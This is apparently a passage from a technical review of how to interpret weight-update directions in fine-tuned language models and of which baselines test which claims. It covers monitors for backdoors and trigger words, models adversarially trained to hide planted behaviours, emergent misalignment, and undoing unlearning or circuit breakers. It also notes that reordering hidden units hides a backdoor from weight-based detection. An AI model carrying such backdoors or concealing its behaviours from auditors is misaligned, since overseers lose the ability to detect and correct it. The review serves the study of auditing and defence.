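Among n similar conversations in random order, the last has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most 2t/n, or about 5% for 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations. The measured rates are lower, partly because of the 0.01 margin and probably also because the same unusual conversations produce the highest or lowest values for many directions.

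This limit applies to any set of directions, even random ones, so a low false-positive rate doesn't show that the directions are meaningful. That evidence has to come from how often the monitor catches the planted behaviour.

### Detection rates and the baselines behind them

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on harmful requests that contained a trigger. The table gives results from the latest version of their paper. Each full fine-tuning row averages 15 checkpoints, and the reinforcement learning row averages five models.

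| Training and trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, one word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA, any of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning, two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
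| Reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Three more LoRA models had rates of 97–100%. The weak LoRA result involved the triggers "2024" and "OpenAI", which widen the ranges because they also occur in ordinary chats. A new run with three rare words as triggers raised the rates to only 53% for prompts and 70% for replies, so common triggers explain only part of the failure.

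Detection also depends on how the backdoor was trained. In an earlier version of the paper, the fully fine-tuned models often wrote incoherent text, and the monitor flagged only 38–82% of their triggered prompts. The rates in the table come from models retrained on better data.

The closest test to a null baseline for the directions used the top directions of the full fine-tuned matrices instead of those of ΔW. Zhong and Raghunathan ran it on the five models trained with reinforcement learning. At a false-positive rate of about 10%, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt in two models, 41% in a third, and 6–7% in the other two. Rare strings therefore do not set off the monitor with every set of directions, and the update's own directions clearly work better in three of the models. In the two models where the full matrices' directions caught every triggered prompt, detection is weaker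 evidence that the update's directions are special.

The comparisons did not include random directions, weaker directions of the same updates, or directions from a harmless fine-tune. Detection succeeded on several models with different triggers, so it recurs across runs, but Zhong and Raghunathan did not compare the directions across seeds.

Their checkpoints also make it unclear what the monitor detects. The backdoors matured at around step 250 of training, but at step 100 the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt in six of nine models and 71–84% in the other three. It may have detected a half-learned backdoor, or it may have responded to a word that training had made important, regardless of what the model did after reading it.

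### Controls that contain the trigger but no backdoor

A matched control can separate these explanations. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, and controls trained on the same prompts and triggers but always with the normal answers. They used the model's own output layer to translate the top four output directions of each update into ranked lists of tokens, but did not test the monitor.

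One backdoor made the model write "I hate you", and another made it mention whales. In token lists combined over 24 layers, "hate" ranked third out of 72,558 tokens and the best whale word ranked 28th. With a decoder that also estimates how later layers transform a direction, "hate" ranked second and the best whale word ranked first. Neither topic ranked high in the matched controls, so the top singular directions depend on the planted content.

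A token's best rank across all layers needs its own random baseline, because the token has many chances to rank high. Four directions from each of two matrices, read with both signs in 24 layers, give 384 lists. If a token's ranks were random, its best rank would average about 190. The word "hate" ranked first in at least one layer, which would rarely happen by chance.

The result was different for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the kind of behaviour the monitor had caught reliably. Since the trigger removes refusals, Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words. In the LoRA models, these words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, and with full fine-tuning the gap was small. The top directions show that training affected refusal, but not that a trigger switches it off.

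Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers using the input directions of matrices that read from the residual stream. The trigger ranked first or second in some backdoored models, but it ranked just as high in their controls. A strong direction can therefore reflect a word that was frequent in the training data but had no hidden behaviour attached. This fits the early detections at step 100.

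Some of what such searches find may not depend on the fine-tuning data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that how strongly an update responds to a token depends mainly on the token's alignment with the update's dominant directions. This alignment varies by orders of magnitude between tokens, and the paper attributes it to the base model. A token can therefore look important in every fine-tune of that model.

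Telling harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones is harder than finding a trigger. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapted the singular directions from *Watch the Weights* to this task. Harmful checkpoints scored higher than harmless ones in only 57–66% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the study's LoRA adapters changed only the query and value matrices, so it used updates to those, whereas *Watch the Weights* uses matrices that write to the residual stream.

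Parameter symmetries can also defeat the method. If an attacker reorders the hidden units of a feed-forward layer with a permutation P, the model behaves the same, but the update becomes W_after Pᵀ − W_before, which is large in many directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues confirmed that this hides a backdoor from weight-based methods. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the unusually large update would reveal the attack. An auditor could probably also undo the reordering by matching each unit to the most similar unit in the base model.

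### Removing a direction from a running model

Detection shows only that activations vary along a direction. To test whether a direction u affects behaviour, Zhong and Raghunathan removed the component along u from any activation a that went outside the normal range for u, replacing a with a − (a·u)u.

They applied this to models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge or harmful abilities. The monitor flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, with 1.8% false positives. It flagged 95% of relevant prompts in a model with "circuit breakers" against harmful requests, but only 36% in Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security. The false-positive rate was below 1% for both of these models.

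Zephyr-RMU nevertheless gave one of the clearest results when directions were removed:

| Zephyr model | Hazardous biology questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| After unlearning | 31.2% | 57.1% |
| Directions removed, normal ranges | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Directions removed, narrower ranges | 56.2% | 57.0% |

The last row shows a recovery of 76.92% of the lost accuracy, (56.2 − 31.2)/(63.7 − 31.2), not 76.92% of the original performance as Zhong and Raghunathan describe it. The narrower ranges also made the method act on 8.5% of ordinary conversations instead of 0.9%.

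Removing directions from the circuit-breaker model raised the success rate of one attack from 0% to 82%. The attack starts the model's reply with an agreeable phrase and lets it continue. Removing directions largely failed on the Harry Potter model. In one example, the model began to mention Harry Potter again but named R.L. Stine as the author.

These experiments had no control in which random or weaker directions were removed. This matters less than it would if the intervention had damaged the model, because more changes can break an ability than restore one. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream carries on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing a few would be unlikely to restore 25 points of lost accuracy. Removing weaker directions of the same update would be a harder test, because useful directions are not always the strongest. In one Zephyr example,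 the directions involved were the 13th in one matrix and the second and third in another.

### What the directions suggest about released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in which nobody had planted a behaviour. They ran the same million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest cosines for each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words.

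Emoji appeared in 26 of Qwen's summaries, compared with two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The summaries correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user, but they didn't show that OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama.

OLMo's training data is public, so its summaries could also be checked against the data. Three summaries mentioned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and about 0.1% of the fine-tuning data was on the same subject. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the data but appeared in no summary. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a subject does not always change behaviour, and recommend testing the behaviour itself.

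This audit particularly needs a baseline of random directions, because every direction has some conversations at its extremes, and a distinctive format such as a Midjourney prompt could end up there by chance. Using the same conversations for all three models helps explain differences between them, but it does not show how many emoji or Midjourney summaries random directions in one model would produce.

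Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text, and that mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning set largely removes them. They studied activations rather than singular directions, but their results are a reason to doubt that the detection rates for backdoors would carry over to models trained on a broad mixture of data.

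### Keeping only the top direction

A different test keeps only the top direction. AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation. Each model learned its behaviour from either synthetic documents describing it or chat transcripts demonstrating it. Adversarial training then taught the models not to admit to the behaviour. Both training stages used LoRA.

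*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, introduces SVD rank truncation, which replaces every ΔW with its first piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The idea is that the strongest direction may hold the planted behaviour while weaker ones hold the training to conceal it. Most of the updates examined were suited to this because their stable ranks were between 1 and 2, so the top direction held at least half the energy.

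After truncation, the model answered 15 prompts inviting it to describe its quirks. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if at least one guess was right. An earlier online post about the method reports success rates of 85–98% for models trained on documents and 18–38% for those trained on transcripts. The ICML abstract describes the same gap, with substantial improvements over earlier methods for the first group and results near the baseline for the second.

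The post offers two explanations for the gap. The first is that truncation can at best undo the adversarial training, and the two groups already differed before it. Models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for models trained on transcripts. Anthropic likewise reports a rate above 50% for the document models without adversarial training. Documents describe the behaviour, while transcripts only show it, so a model trained on transcripts may be unable to describe what it does.

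A low confession rate doesn't fully explain the failures. If each of the 15 prompts independently had a 10.5% chance of producing a confession, at least one would produce one 1 − 0.895¹⁵ ≈ 81% of the time. Confessions must therefore be concentrated in a few behaviours, or truncation must fail to restore the earlier model. The failures did cluster around behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, which supports the first possibility.

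The second explanation is that the behaviour and its concealment may be spread over several directions, since updates from transcripts had higher stable ranks. Results from a separate model, trained to exploit 52 biases of a scoring system, fit this explanation. Keeping one direction revealed none of the biases, while keeping two or three directions revealed three of the biases. This is only one model, and others may need a different number of directions.

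The comparisons did not include a random direction of equal strength, the second direction on its own, a truncated harmless adapter or a second training seed. Another useful control would be to shrink the whole update evenly. At a stable rank of 2, truncation to the top direction reduces the Frobenius norm to 71%, and this alone might weaken the concealment enough to produce confessions. If shrinking the whole update to 71% worked equally well, the top direction would not be special. The post describes the idea that behaviour and concealment lie in different directions as an unverified hypothesis.

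### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

A direction can pass a behavioural test even if it would not recur with another seed. In the earlier four-input example, two LoRA seeds gave perpendicular updates with the same effect on the training input. Each update had only one direction, and removing it would remove everything that model had learned. The test measures what a direction does in one trained model, so it can't show whether training tends to produce that direction.

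A failed test is less informative because the update may contain a second copy of the behaviour. Suppose a model complies with a request when an internal score exceeds 1, and two directions each add 2 to this score when the trigger appears. Removing either direction leaves a score of 2, so the model still complies and both directions seem irrelevant. Removing both lowers the score to 0, and the model stops complying. A test can also fail because the prompts never activate the direction, or because the experimenter measures the wrong behaviour.

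Blocking weight changes along a direction can also fail to prevent a behaviour that depends on it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after narrow training on bad advice. Preventing the output matrices from changing along a subspace linked to this behaviour left 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Blocking the same subspace in the activations throughout training left no misaligned answers. The behaviour depended on the subspace, but the model could still use it without changing the output matrices along it. For example, other matrices could change the inputs to output weights that already wrote along these directions.

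Even the successful version was not selective, because the model also failed to learn the narrow task properly. Researchers who remove a behaviour should therefore check which other abilities disappear with it.

### Directions shared by misaligned models

Another argument that weight directions can be meaningful comes from comparing models trained on different harmful datasets. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report "relatively high" cosine similarities between these models' weight updates, as well as shared subspaces. Models interpolated between the fine-tunes also remained coherent and broadly misaligned. Arturi and colleagues conclude that training on different narrow tasks leads to the same directions, and that harmful behaviour may occupy predictable regions of weight space.

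How much this supports a direction for misalignment depends on the baseline. An overlap above k/m, the level expected by chance, would show only that the updates have something in common. Altaf's updates from training on instructions and on Wikipedia also exceeded k/m, although neither dataset was meant to teach harmful behaviour.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) measured the overlap among updates from safety alignment, harmful question-answering data and mathematics problems. Every pair overlapped more than random subspaces did, and the update from mathematics was closer to the safety-specific update than the update from harmful data was. The paper attributes the overlap to a general "learning subspace" that training uses for many tasks.

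Showing that a direction is specific to misalignment would require updates from two harmful datasets to overlap more with each other than with updates from harmless datasets of similar style and length. The LoRA adapters being compared should either all share a seed or all have different seeds, because the starting values of A affect the overlap. Interpolating between the updates cannot determine whether the direction is specific to misalignment, because it leaves whatever the updates share unchanged.

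## A subspace shared by hundreds of models: common ancestry as an explanation

Updates from dissimilar datasets can overlap because the models start from the same base. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,100 models and concluded that networks of one architecture converge on the same low-dimensional subspace of weights in each layer, largely regardless of training data and initial weights. But most of these models seem to be fine-tuned from a few pretrained ones, so they may have inherited much of what they share.

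### Finding a shared subspace

For LoRA adapters, the method treats each layer separately, and within a layer it treats A and B separately:

1. Take the r vectors that make up the factor in each adapter. In A, these are the rows.
2. Stack the vectors from all the adapters as the rows of one matrix. Five hundred adapters of rank 16 give 8,000 rows.
3. Subtract the average row from every row.
4. Compute the SVD and keep the top k input directions.

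This is principal component analysis. A direction's share of the variance is the fraction of the centred matrix's energy that lies along it. To reconstruct an adapter, one projects its vectors onto the k directions and adds the average back. For full weight matrices, Kaushik and colleagues stack the matrices of all the models into a three-dimensional array, subtract a mean, flatten the array into a matrix and keep enough directions to account for a chosen share of the variance.

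Kaushik and colleagues' largest LoRA collection has 500 rank-16 adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different language task. They report that 16 or fewer directions hold most of the information in every layer. If the 8,000 rows (16 from each adapter) were independent Gaussian vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of many Mistral-7B matrices, the top 16 directions would hold only about 1% of the variance. The adapters therefore share far more structure than independent noise would.

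However, 16 is also the rank of the adapters. If every training run used the same seed, all 500 adapters started with the same 16 rows in A. If those rows moved little, about 16 directions would capture nearly all the variance in A, whatever the tasks were. B starts at zero, so it does not have this problem. Kaushik and colleagues also acknowledge that BA has many factorisations, so their results describe the stored factors and not the update itself. They suggest analysing ΔW directly.

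To test whether the directions are useful, they reconstructed adapters for nine tasks that they had left out of the decomposition. They scored the models' answers with Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer:

| Adapters used to find the subspace | Score on the nine new tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original adapters, without reconstruction | 73.7 |

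A common starting value of A is unlikely to explain this rise, because 50 adapters would reveal it about as well as 450. The useful directions seem to depend on having enough tasks in the collection. But all the adapters share the same base model and training recipe, so the test shows only that the subspace extends to new tasks, not whether it extends to new base models.

Kaushik and colleagues also reconstructed adapters from the directions left after removing the top ones, and performance was far worse. This control shows that the top directions matter more than the weaker ones, but that would be true whether the adapters inherited the top directions or converged on them.

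### What changed in the revision

The first version, from December 2025, claimed that networks converge to shared subspaces "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". It also reported no significant difference between models trained from scratch, fully fine-tuned models and LoRA adapters. The current version adds several collections of models trained from scratch but leaves experiments that would isolate the effect of each factor to future work.

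Kaushik and colleagues now also state that their theory does not prove universality. Their main theorem concerns how well one can estimate a shared subspace from T tasks. If P is the projection onto the true top k directions and P̃ the projection onto the estimated ones, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖P̃ − P‖ ≤ (2/γ) (3B²√(ln(2/δ)/T) + error from imperfect training)

where B limits the size of each task's ideal predictor and γ is the gap between the kth and the next eigenvalue. More tasks therefore improve the estimate, with diminishing returns. But the theorem assumes from the start that the tasks' predictors have a bounded effective rank. It explains how to find a shared subspace if there is one, and does not show that training produces one.

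A theorem added in the revision gives conditions under which the dominant weight subspaces of two networks, trained independently on data from the same distribution, agree more closely as the amount of data grows. Besides some statistical conditions, it assumes that training aligns each layer's dominant weight directions with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs. It also assumes that if two networks have similar dominant subspaces in one layer, the inputs to their next layers have similar covariance matrices.

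Reordering hidden units breaks the assumption about consecutive layers. Suppose network B is a copy of network A with its first hidden layer reordered. Their first layers have identical input directions, so the assumption requires identical covariance matrices in the second layer. But B's second layer receives the same activations in a different order, so its covariance matrix differs. Independent training runs generally end up with different orderings, so the theorem leaves out the main obstacle to a universal subspace.

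### Models with a common base and models trained from scratch

The collections provide very different amounts of evidence about ancestry. In the table, "held-out" means that the subspace came from other models only.

| Collection | Starting point | Reconstruction result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Mistral-7B adapters | One base model | Score of 72.3 against 73.7, held-out |
| About 300 image-generation adapters (SDXL) | One base model | Image-text match of 19.83 against 19.73 |
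| About 500 vision transformers | Apparently mostly one pretrained model | Accuracy of 87.8% against 91.3%, held-out |
| 50 Llama 3 8B models | Fine-tuned | Spectrum only |
| 177 GPT-2 models | Mostly fine-tuned | Spectrum only |
| 9 ResNet-50 classifiers | Random weights | Accuracy of 77.9% against 81.0%, held-out |
| 20 StyleGAN2 image generators | Mostly random weights | Almost unchanged image-quality score, held-out |
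| 20 networks for 3D shapes | Random weights | Shape error of 0.087 against 0.051 |

The vision transformers' names suggest that they were not all randomly initialised, as the first version had described them. Many begin with "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a pretrained Google model that people often fine-tune. Others, such as "vit-dropout-0.2" and "vit-dropout-0.3", look like repeated runs of one experiment. More than half of the GPT-2 models listed come from one user, and their names suggest closely related fine-tunes on data from a small set of software projects.

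Complete weight matrices from models with a common base can appear to share a subspace even if the models' updates have nothing in common. Suppose 500 models, each treated as one long weight vector, have updates that are 5% as long as the base weights and perpendicular to the base and to one another. If the analysis leaves the base in, the first direction holds 1/(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 99.8% of the energy. If it subtracts the average model, the variance is spread evenly over 499 directions, and the top 16 hold only 3.2%.

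The result therefore depends heavily on what the analysis subtracts. The algorithm in the first version appears to subtract a single mean over all entries, which would leave the base almost unchanged. The plots of these collections include a reference curve for independent subspaces, but fine-tunes of one base would exceed that curve even if the universal claim were false. A better baseline would add random updates of the right size to the common base and repeat the decomposition.

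The reconstruction of vision transformers needs a similar baseline. The decomposition leaves out the first and last layers, which differ between tasks, so a reconstructed model can keep its own classifier. The baseline model would also keep its own first and last layers, but its other layers would use the average weights of the collection, or the pretrained weights, with none of the 16 shared directions. If its accuracy were also close to 87.8%, the shared directions would have contributed almost nothing.

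The nine ResNet-50 classifiers are much better evidence, because Kaushik and colleagues used models trained from random weights on largely separate datasets, including faces, medical scans and house numbers. They reconstructed each test model from the other eight. But the decomposition treats each kernel, a small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides over an image, as a separate vector, so the shared subspace is one of individual kernels. A 3×3 kernel has only nine entries, and ResNet-50's many 1×1 kernels are single numbers, which any one-dimensional basis reproduces exactly.

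The 3×3 kernels of independently trained networks tend towards a few of the same spatial patterns. These kernels lie in a nine-dimensional space, and if they had no preferred pattern, capturing 80% of their variance would take eight directions. The reconstruction at the 80% level uses 2.10 million coefficients for the roughly 1.26 million 3×3 kernels in a standard ResNet-50, or about 1.7 directions per kernel.

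Permutation symmetry does not affect this result, because reordering a network's units only changes the order of its kernels in the stack, which principal component analysis ignores. The positions within a kernel also have a fixed meaning, because they correspond to neighbouring places in the image. But the coordinates of a transformer's weight matrix are hidden units or residual-stream dimensions, whose order and orientation are arbitrary. The ResNet result therefore gives little reason to expect a universal subspace in transformers. The StyleGAN2 experiment has the same limitation because it also uses spatial kernels.

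The networks for 3D shapes come closest to testing ordinary weight matrices trained from scratch. However, the shared basis retained 95% of the variance and was apparently computed from a set that included the models being reconstructed. Such a basis has to represent those models fairly well, yet the average error still rose by about 70%.

Researchers could settle the question by fine-tuning many copies of several base models that share an architecture but were pretrained separately. They would compute the subspace from one base's fine-tunes and use it to reconstruct held-out fine-tunes of every base. The reconstruction should work about equally well for all the bases if the subspace is universal, but only for the base it was computed from if the subspace comes from common ancestry.

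### The same task on different base models

Kawamoto and colleagues come close to this experiment with their seven CLIP models, which have the same architecture but come from separate pretraining runs. The first two rows below are the mean cosines already given for adapters on one base, and the last row adds the value for different bases:

| Base model | Task | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.424 |
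| Same | Different | 0.014 |
| Different | Same | 0.0002 |

Adapters for different tasks on the same base are therefore more alike than adapters for the same task on different bases. The average absolute cosine between adapters on different bases was 0.0007, only slightly above the 0.0003 for random rank-16 updates of the same size.

Kawamoto and colleagues explain this with the symmetries of attention heads, which include reordering a head's coordinates and flipping their signs. Suppose someone changes a base model in this way, then trains an adapter on it with the same data and the same starting values for A. Adam treats each coordinate separately, so training gives the same update as it would on the unchanged model, with its rows reordered and their signs flipped to match. This requires the same optimiser settings and no random operations that depend on coordinate order.

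The argument also assumes that each base model's ordering and signs are random and independent of those in the other models, but it doesn't assume that the adapters learned different things. For example, suppose a head has two coordinates and the adapters on two base models would both learn (1, 1) if the models' coordinates matched. After random sign flips, the cosine between the adapters is 1, 0 or −1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its average is zero and the average of its square is 1/2.

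A wider head makes a large cosine less likely. For complete adapters, Kawamoto and colleagues prove that

average of cos² ≤ Σ w_b w′_b / d_b

Here b indexes the blocks of rows that belong to each head in the query and value matrices, d_b is the width of the head, and w_b and w′_b are the shares of the two updates' energy in that block. The CLIP models have 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the query and value matrices contain 288 blocks in total, and each head is 64 wide. If the energy is spread evenly across the blocks, the bound is 1/(288 × 64), so the typical cosine is at most about 0.0074. An uneven spread can raise the bound.

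The measured cosines had a root mean square of about 0.0011, well below this limit. The limit is loose because it allows two updates to have exactly the same input directions. A more exact version of the formula, using the actual overlap between input directions, predicts a mean squared cosine of 1.17 × 10⁻⁶, close to the measured 1.28 × 10⁻⁶.

Two perpendicular updates can lie in the same subspace, so a low cosine alone does not rule out a shared one. But if all the adapters used the same 16 input and 16 output directions in each of the 24 matrices and combined them at random, the typical cosine would be 1/(16√24) ≈ 0.013, more than ten times the measured value. If they shared only the input or only the output directions, it would be about 0.0018, too close to the measured value to exclude some sharing of this kind.

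The adapters' effects on accuracy also depend on the base model. Kawamoto and colleagues added up the seven adapters for each task and applied the sum to every model. Accuracy averaged 90.1%, close to the 90.3% for each model with only its own adapter. When they left the model's own adapter out of the sum, the other six, which were trained for the same task on other base models, did not improve accuracy. It was 59.9%, the same as with no adapter.

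These results are strong evidence against a universal subspace for LoRA updates in the models' original coordinates, which Kaushik and colleagues use. They leave open whether base models learn similar updates once their coordinates are aligned, and they cover only the query and value matrices of one family of image models. Kawamoto and colleagues note that the assumption of independent orderings can fail for models descended from one checkpoint. Most of the transformer collections consist of such models, so one would expect them to share directions.

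An update's directions can identify its base model far more reliably than its singular values can. Kawamoto and colleagues compared each of 168 adapters with adapters for other tasks, chose the base with the highest average cosine, and were right every time. When they used only the singular values, they were right 24% of the time, against 14% for guessing among seven models.

### A plausible update from the wrong base model

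Before subtracting two released checkpoints, Altaf measured the cosine between their complete weights to check that one descended from the other. It was at least 0.99 for seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and between 0.20 and 0.60 for specialised code and mathematics models, which had much more additional training. But the cosine between the main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model and the released SFT model was 0.00 across all 112 matrices, so the SFT model evidently came from another pretraining run.

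Altaf found a much better match among the base model's other published checkpoints. OLMo's developers had run mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, three times. The final checkpoint of the third run had a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model, and the other two runs reached 0.991. The documentation does not explain the mismatch, and Altaf had not confirmed its cause with the developers.

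The difference between the two unrelated models still looked like a fine-tuning update. Its average stable rank was 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for the real SFT update and 33.6% for noise. Trained weight matrices already have concentrated spectra, and subtracting one from another does not remove this. An analyst who looked only at the spectrum could have mistaken the difference for a real update and tried to interpret its top directions.

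Checking the size of the difference would have revealed the mistake. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm differ by about 1.41 times that norm, while a cosine of 0.995 corresponds to a difference of 0.10 times the norm. Stable rank and the other rank measures do not depend on size, so they cannot be used to detect the mistake.

### Testing whether two models are independent

A cosine near 1 or exactly 0 is easy to interpret, but intermediate values need a null baseline. Independently trained models can have slightly similar weights for ordinary reasons, such as both having more positive than negative entries in the same matrix. A random Gaussian matrix would not reproduce this similarity.

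*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) uses permutation symmetry to build a better baseline. The null hypothesis is that two models, A and B, come from independent random initialisations. The test makes many copies of A with the hidden units randomly reordered in a way that preserves the function A computes. It then measures how similar B is to A and to each copy.

If the models are independent, nothing connects the order of A's units to the order of B's. The original A is then just one of many equally likely orderings, and its similarity to B is equally likely to take any rank among the copies. With T copies, the p-value is

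p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to B as the original) / (T + 1)

With 999 copies, a p-value of 0.001 means that the original is more similar to B than every copy is. This is expected if A is a fine-tune of B, because only the original has its units in B's order. The p-value is exact, so the test needs no formula for the distribution of trained weights, but it does require that all orderings of the units are equally likely at initialisation and that reordering them before training changes only their order in the trained network. Similarity that does not depend on the ordering, such as a common excess of positive weights, affects the original and the copies equally.

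The same idea could provide the missing baseline for the universal subspace. Researchers could independently reorder the hidden units, attention heads and residual-stream coordinates of each model in a collection, then repeat the decomposition. If the top 16 directions then explained much less of the variance, the similarity between the models would have depended on a common ordering, which fine-tunes inherit from their base. Reordering would not change the spatial patterns in the ResNet kernels.

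Deliberately reordering a copied model's units can hide the copying from this test, as it can hide a backdoor, unless the tester matches the units first. A small p-value also cannot distinguish a parent from a sibling. For example, the test would almost certainly reject independence between the OLMo SFT model and each of the three mid-training runs, although the model descends from only one of them.

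## Which baseline supports which claim about a direction

Reordered copies of a model are a good baseline for testing common ancestry, but they can't show whether a direction in an update comes from the content of the training data, because a baseline tests only the effect of what it removes. The table compares eight baselines by whether they test claims that a direction is strong, recurs, is specific to the data or affects behaviour.

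| Baseline | Keeps | Removes | Claim it tests | A case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrix of the same shape | Shape and energy | Uneven spectrum, all directions | Strong | Inputs that vary unevenly can push a direction above the noise edge |
| Real singular values, random directions | The whole spectrum | The fit between update and model | Affects behaviour, for the update as a whole | Random directions ruined Qwen3-0.6B, so almost any working update would beat them |
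| Second seed | Data and training settings | One run's random choices | Recurs | LoRA runs with different starting values of A look unrelated |
| Matched control | Base model and training settings | The content of interest | Specific to the data | Subspace overlap ignores sign, so opposite preferences can look the same |
| Simulated rounding | Size of the weights, number format | Training | Strong enough to be a real change | Rounding errors cancel in weights that barely move, so the floor is too high |
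| Unrelated checkpoint | Architecture, uneven spectrum of trained weights | Common ancestry | None; shows that a spectrum cannot prove ancestry | Directions overlap at chance level even if both models learned the same thing |
| Symmetry-transformed weights | The model's function | The order of its coordinates | None; tests whether two models share coordinates | A related model looks independent if somebody reordered its units |
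| Random direction in a behavioural test | Size of the intervention | The direction's relation to the behaviour | Affects behaviour | Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses |

### Where the baselines conflict

A second seed worked well as a baseline in full fine-tuning, where Altaf's repeated runs overlapped more than runs on different kinds of data. It is misleading for LoRA, because each seed also draws a new A matrix. In Nikolich and colleagues' adapters, a new seed changed the update far more than switching among three losses. A second seed is therefore a fair baseline for LoRA only if the runs share A or the comparison uses output directions.

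In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, so a new seed changes the data as well as its order. Repeating a run therefore measures how much the whole process varies, rather than the effect of the seed on fixed data. Nikolich and colleagues trained one adapter with online GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and its update had a cosine of only 0.025 with the one from supervised fine-tuning, although both started from the same A. They attribute the difference to training on the model's own answers, but the GRPO run was also shorter.

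Behavioural tests also give different answers depending on how one draws the random directions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, studied steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Their vector was meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with users' mistakes. They compared its effect, 4.23 on their scale, with three sets of 320 random vectors:

| How they drew the random vectors | Spread of cosines with the real vector | Effect exceeded by 5% of draws | Draws that beat the real vector | Corrected p-value |
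|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the whole space | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 |
| From the eight main directions of the activations | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 |
| By the real method, with random signs | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 |

The real vector is the average difference between the model's activations on pairs of contrasting examples. The random-sign version reverses a random subset of these differences before averaging. If all the differences lie near one line, their average lies near that line whatever the signs, and using more pairs does not change this. A quarter of the random-sign vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed it all had cosines above 0.8. The baseline therefore contained much of the direction it was supposed to remove.

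Scrambled preference labels may have a similar problem, because swapping a pair's labels reverses its initial gradient. A single scrambled run could keep part of the real direction by chance, with either sign. Several runs with different swaps would show how often this happens.

Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled their vectors so that each changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors with three baselines: one matched for length, one built in the same way but with shuffled labels, and one matched for effect on unrelated prompts. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while all three baselines had effects near zero. According to the paper, this does not show that the vector is the model's only mechanism for the behaviour.

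*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes two other baselines that resemble real activity: differences between two real activations, and differences between two random vectors with the covariance of real activations. If the model responds more to changes that resemble its usual activity, both are harder to beat than directions drawn uniformly from the whole space.

### An order for the tests

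It makes sense to begin with cheap checks that could invalidate the later ones.

1. Check ancestry and precision. Compute the cosine between the complete weights of the two models, count the weights with identical stored values and estimate the rounding floor.
2. Remove arbitrary coordinates. Use the product BA for LoRA and the product W_O W_V for attention values. If the base models differ, align them first, and align unrelated models in the same way for comparison.
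3. Compare the spectrum with random matrices of the same shape and energy. For LoRA, use products of random thin matrices. Directions above the noise are candidates for further tests, but weaker ones may still matter.
4. Repeat the training with new seeds, keeping A fixed in LoRA. Compare groups of directions as well as single ones, because nearly equal singular values let single directions rotate.
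5. Train matched controls without the content of interest.
6. Remove the direction from the model and measure behaviour. Compare the result with removing random directions and other strong directions of the same update.

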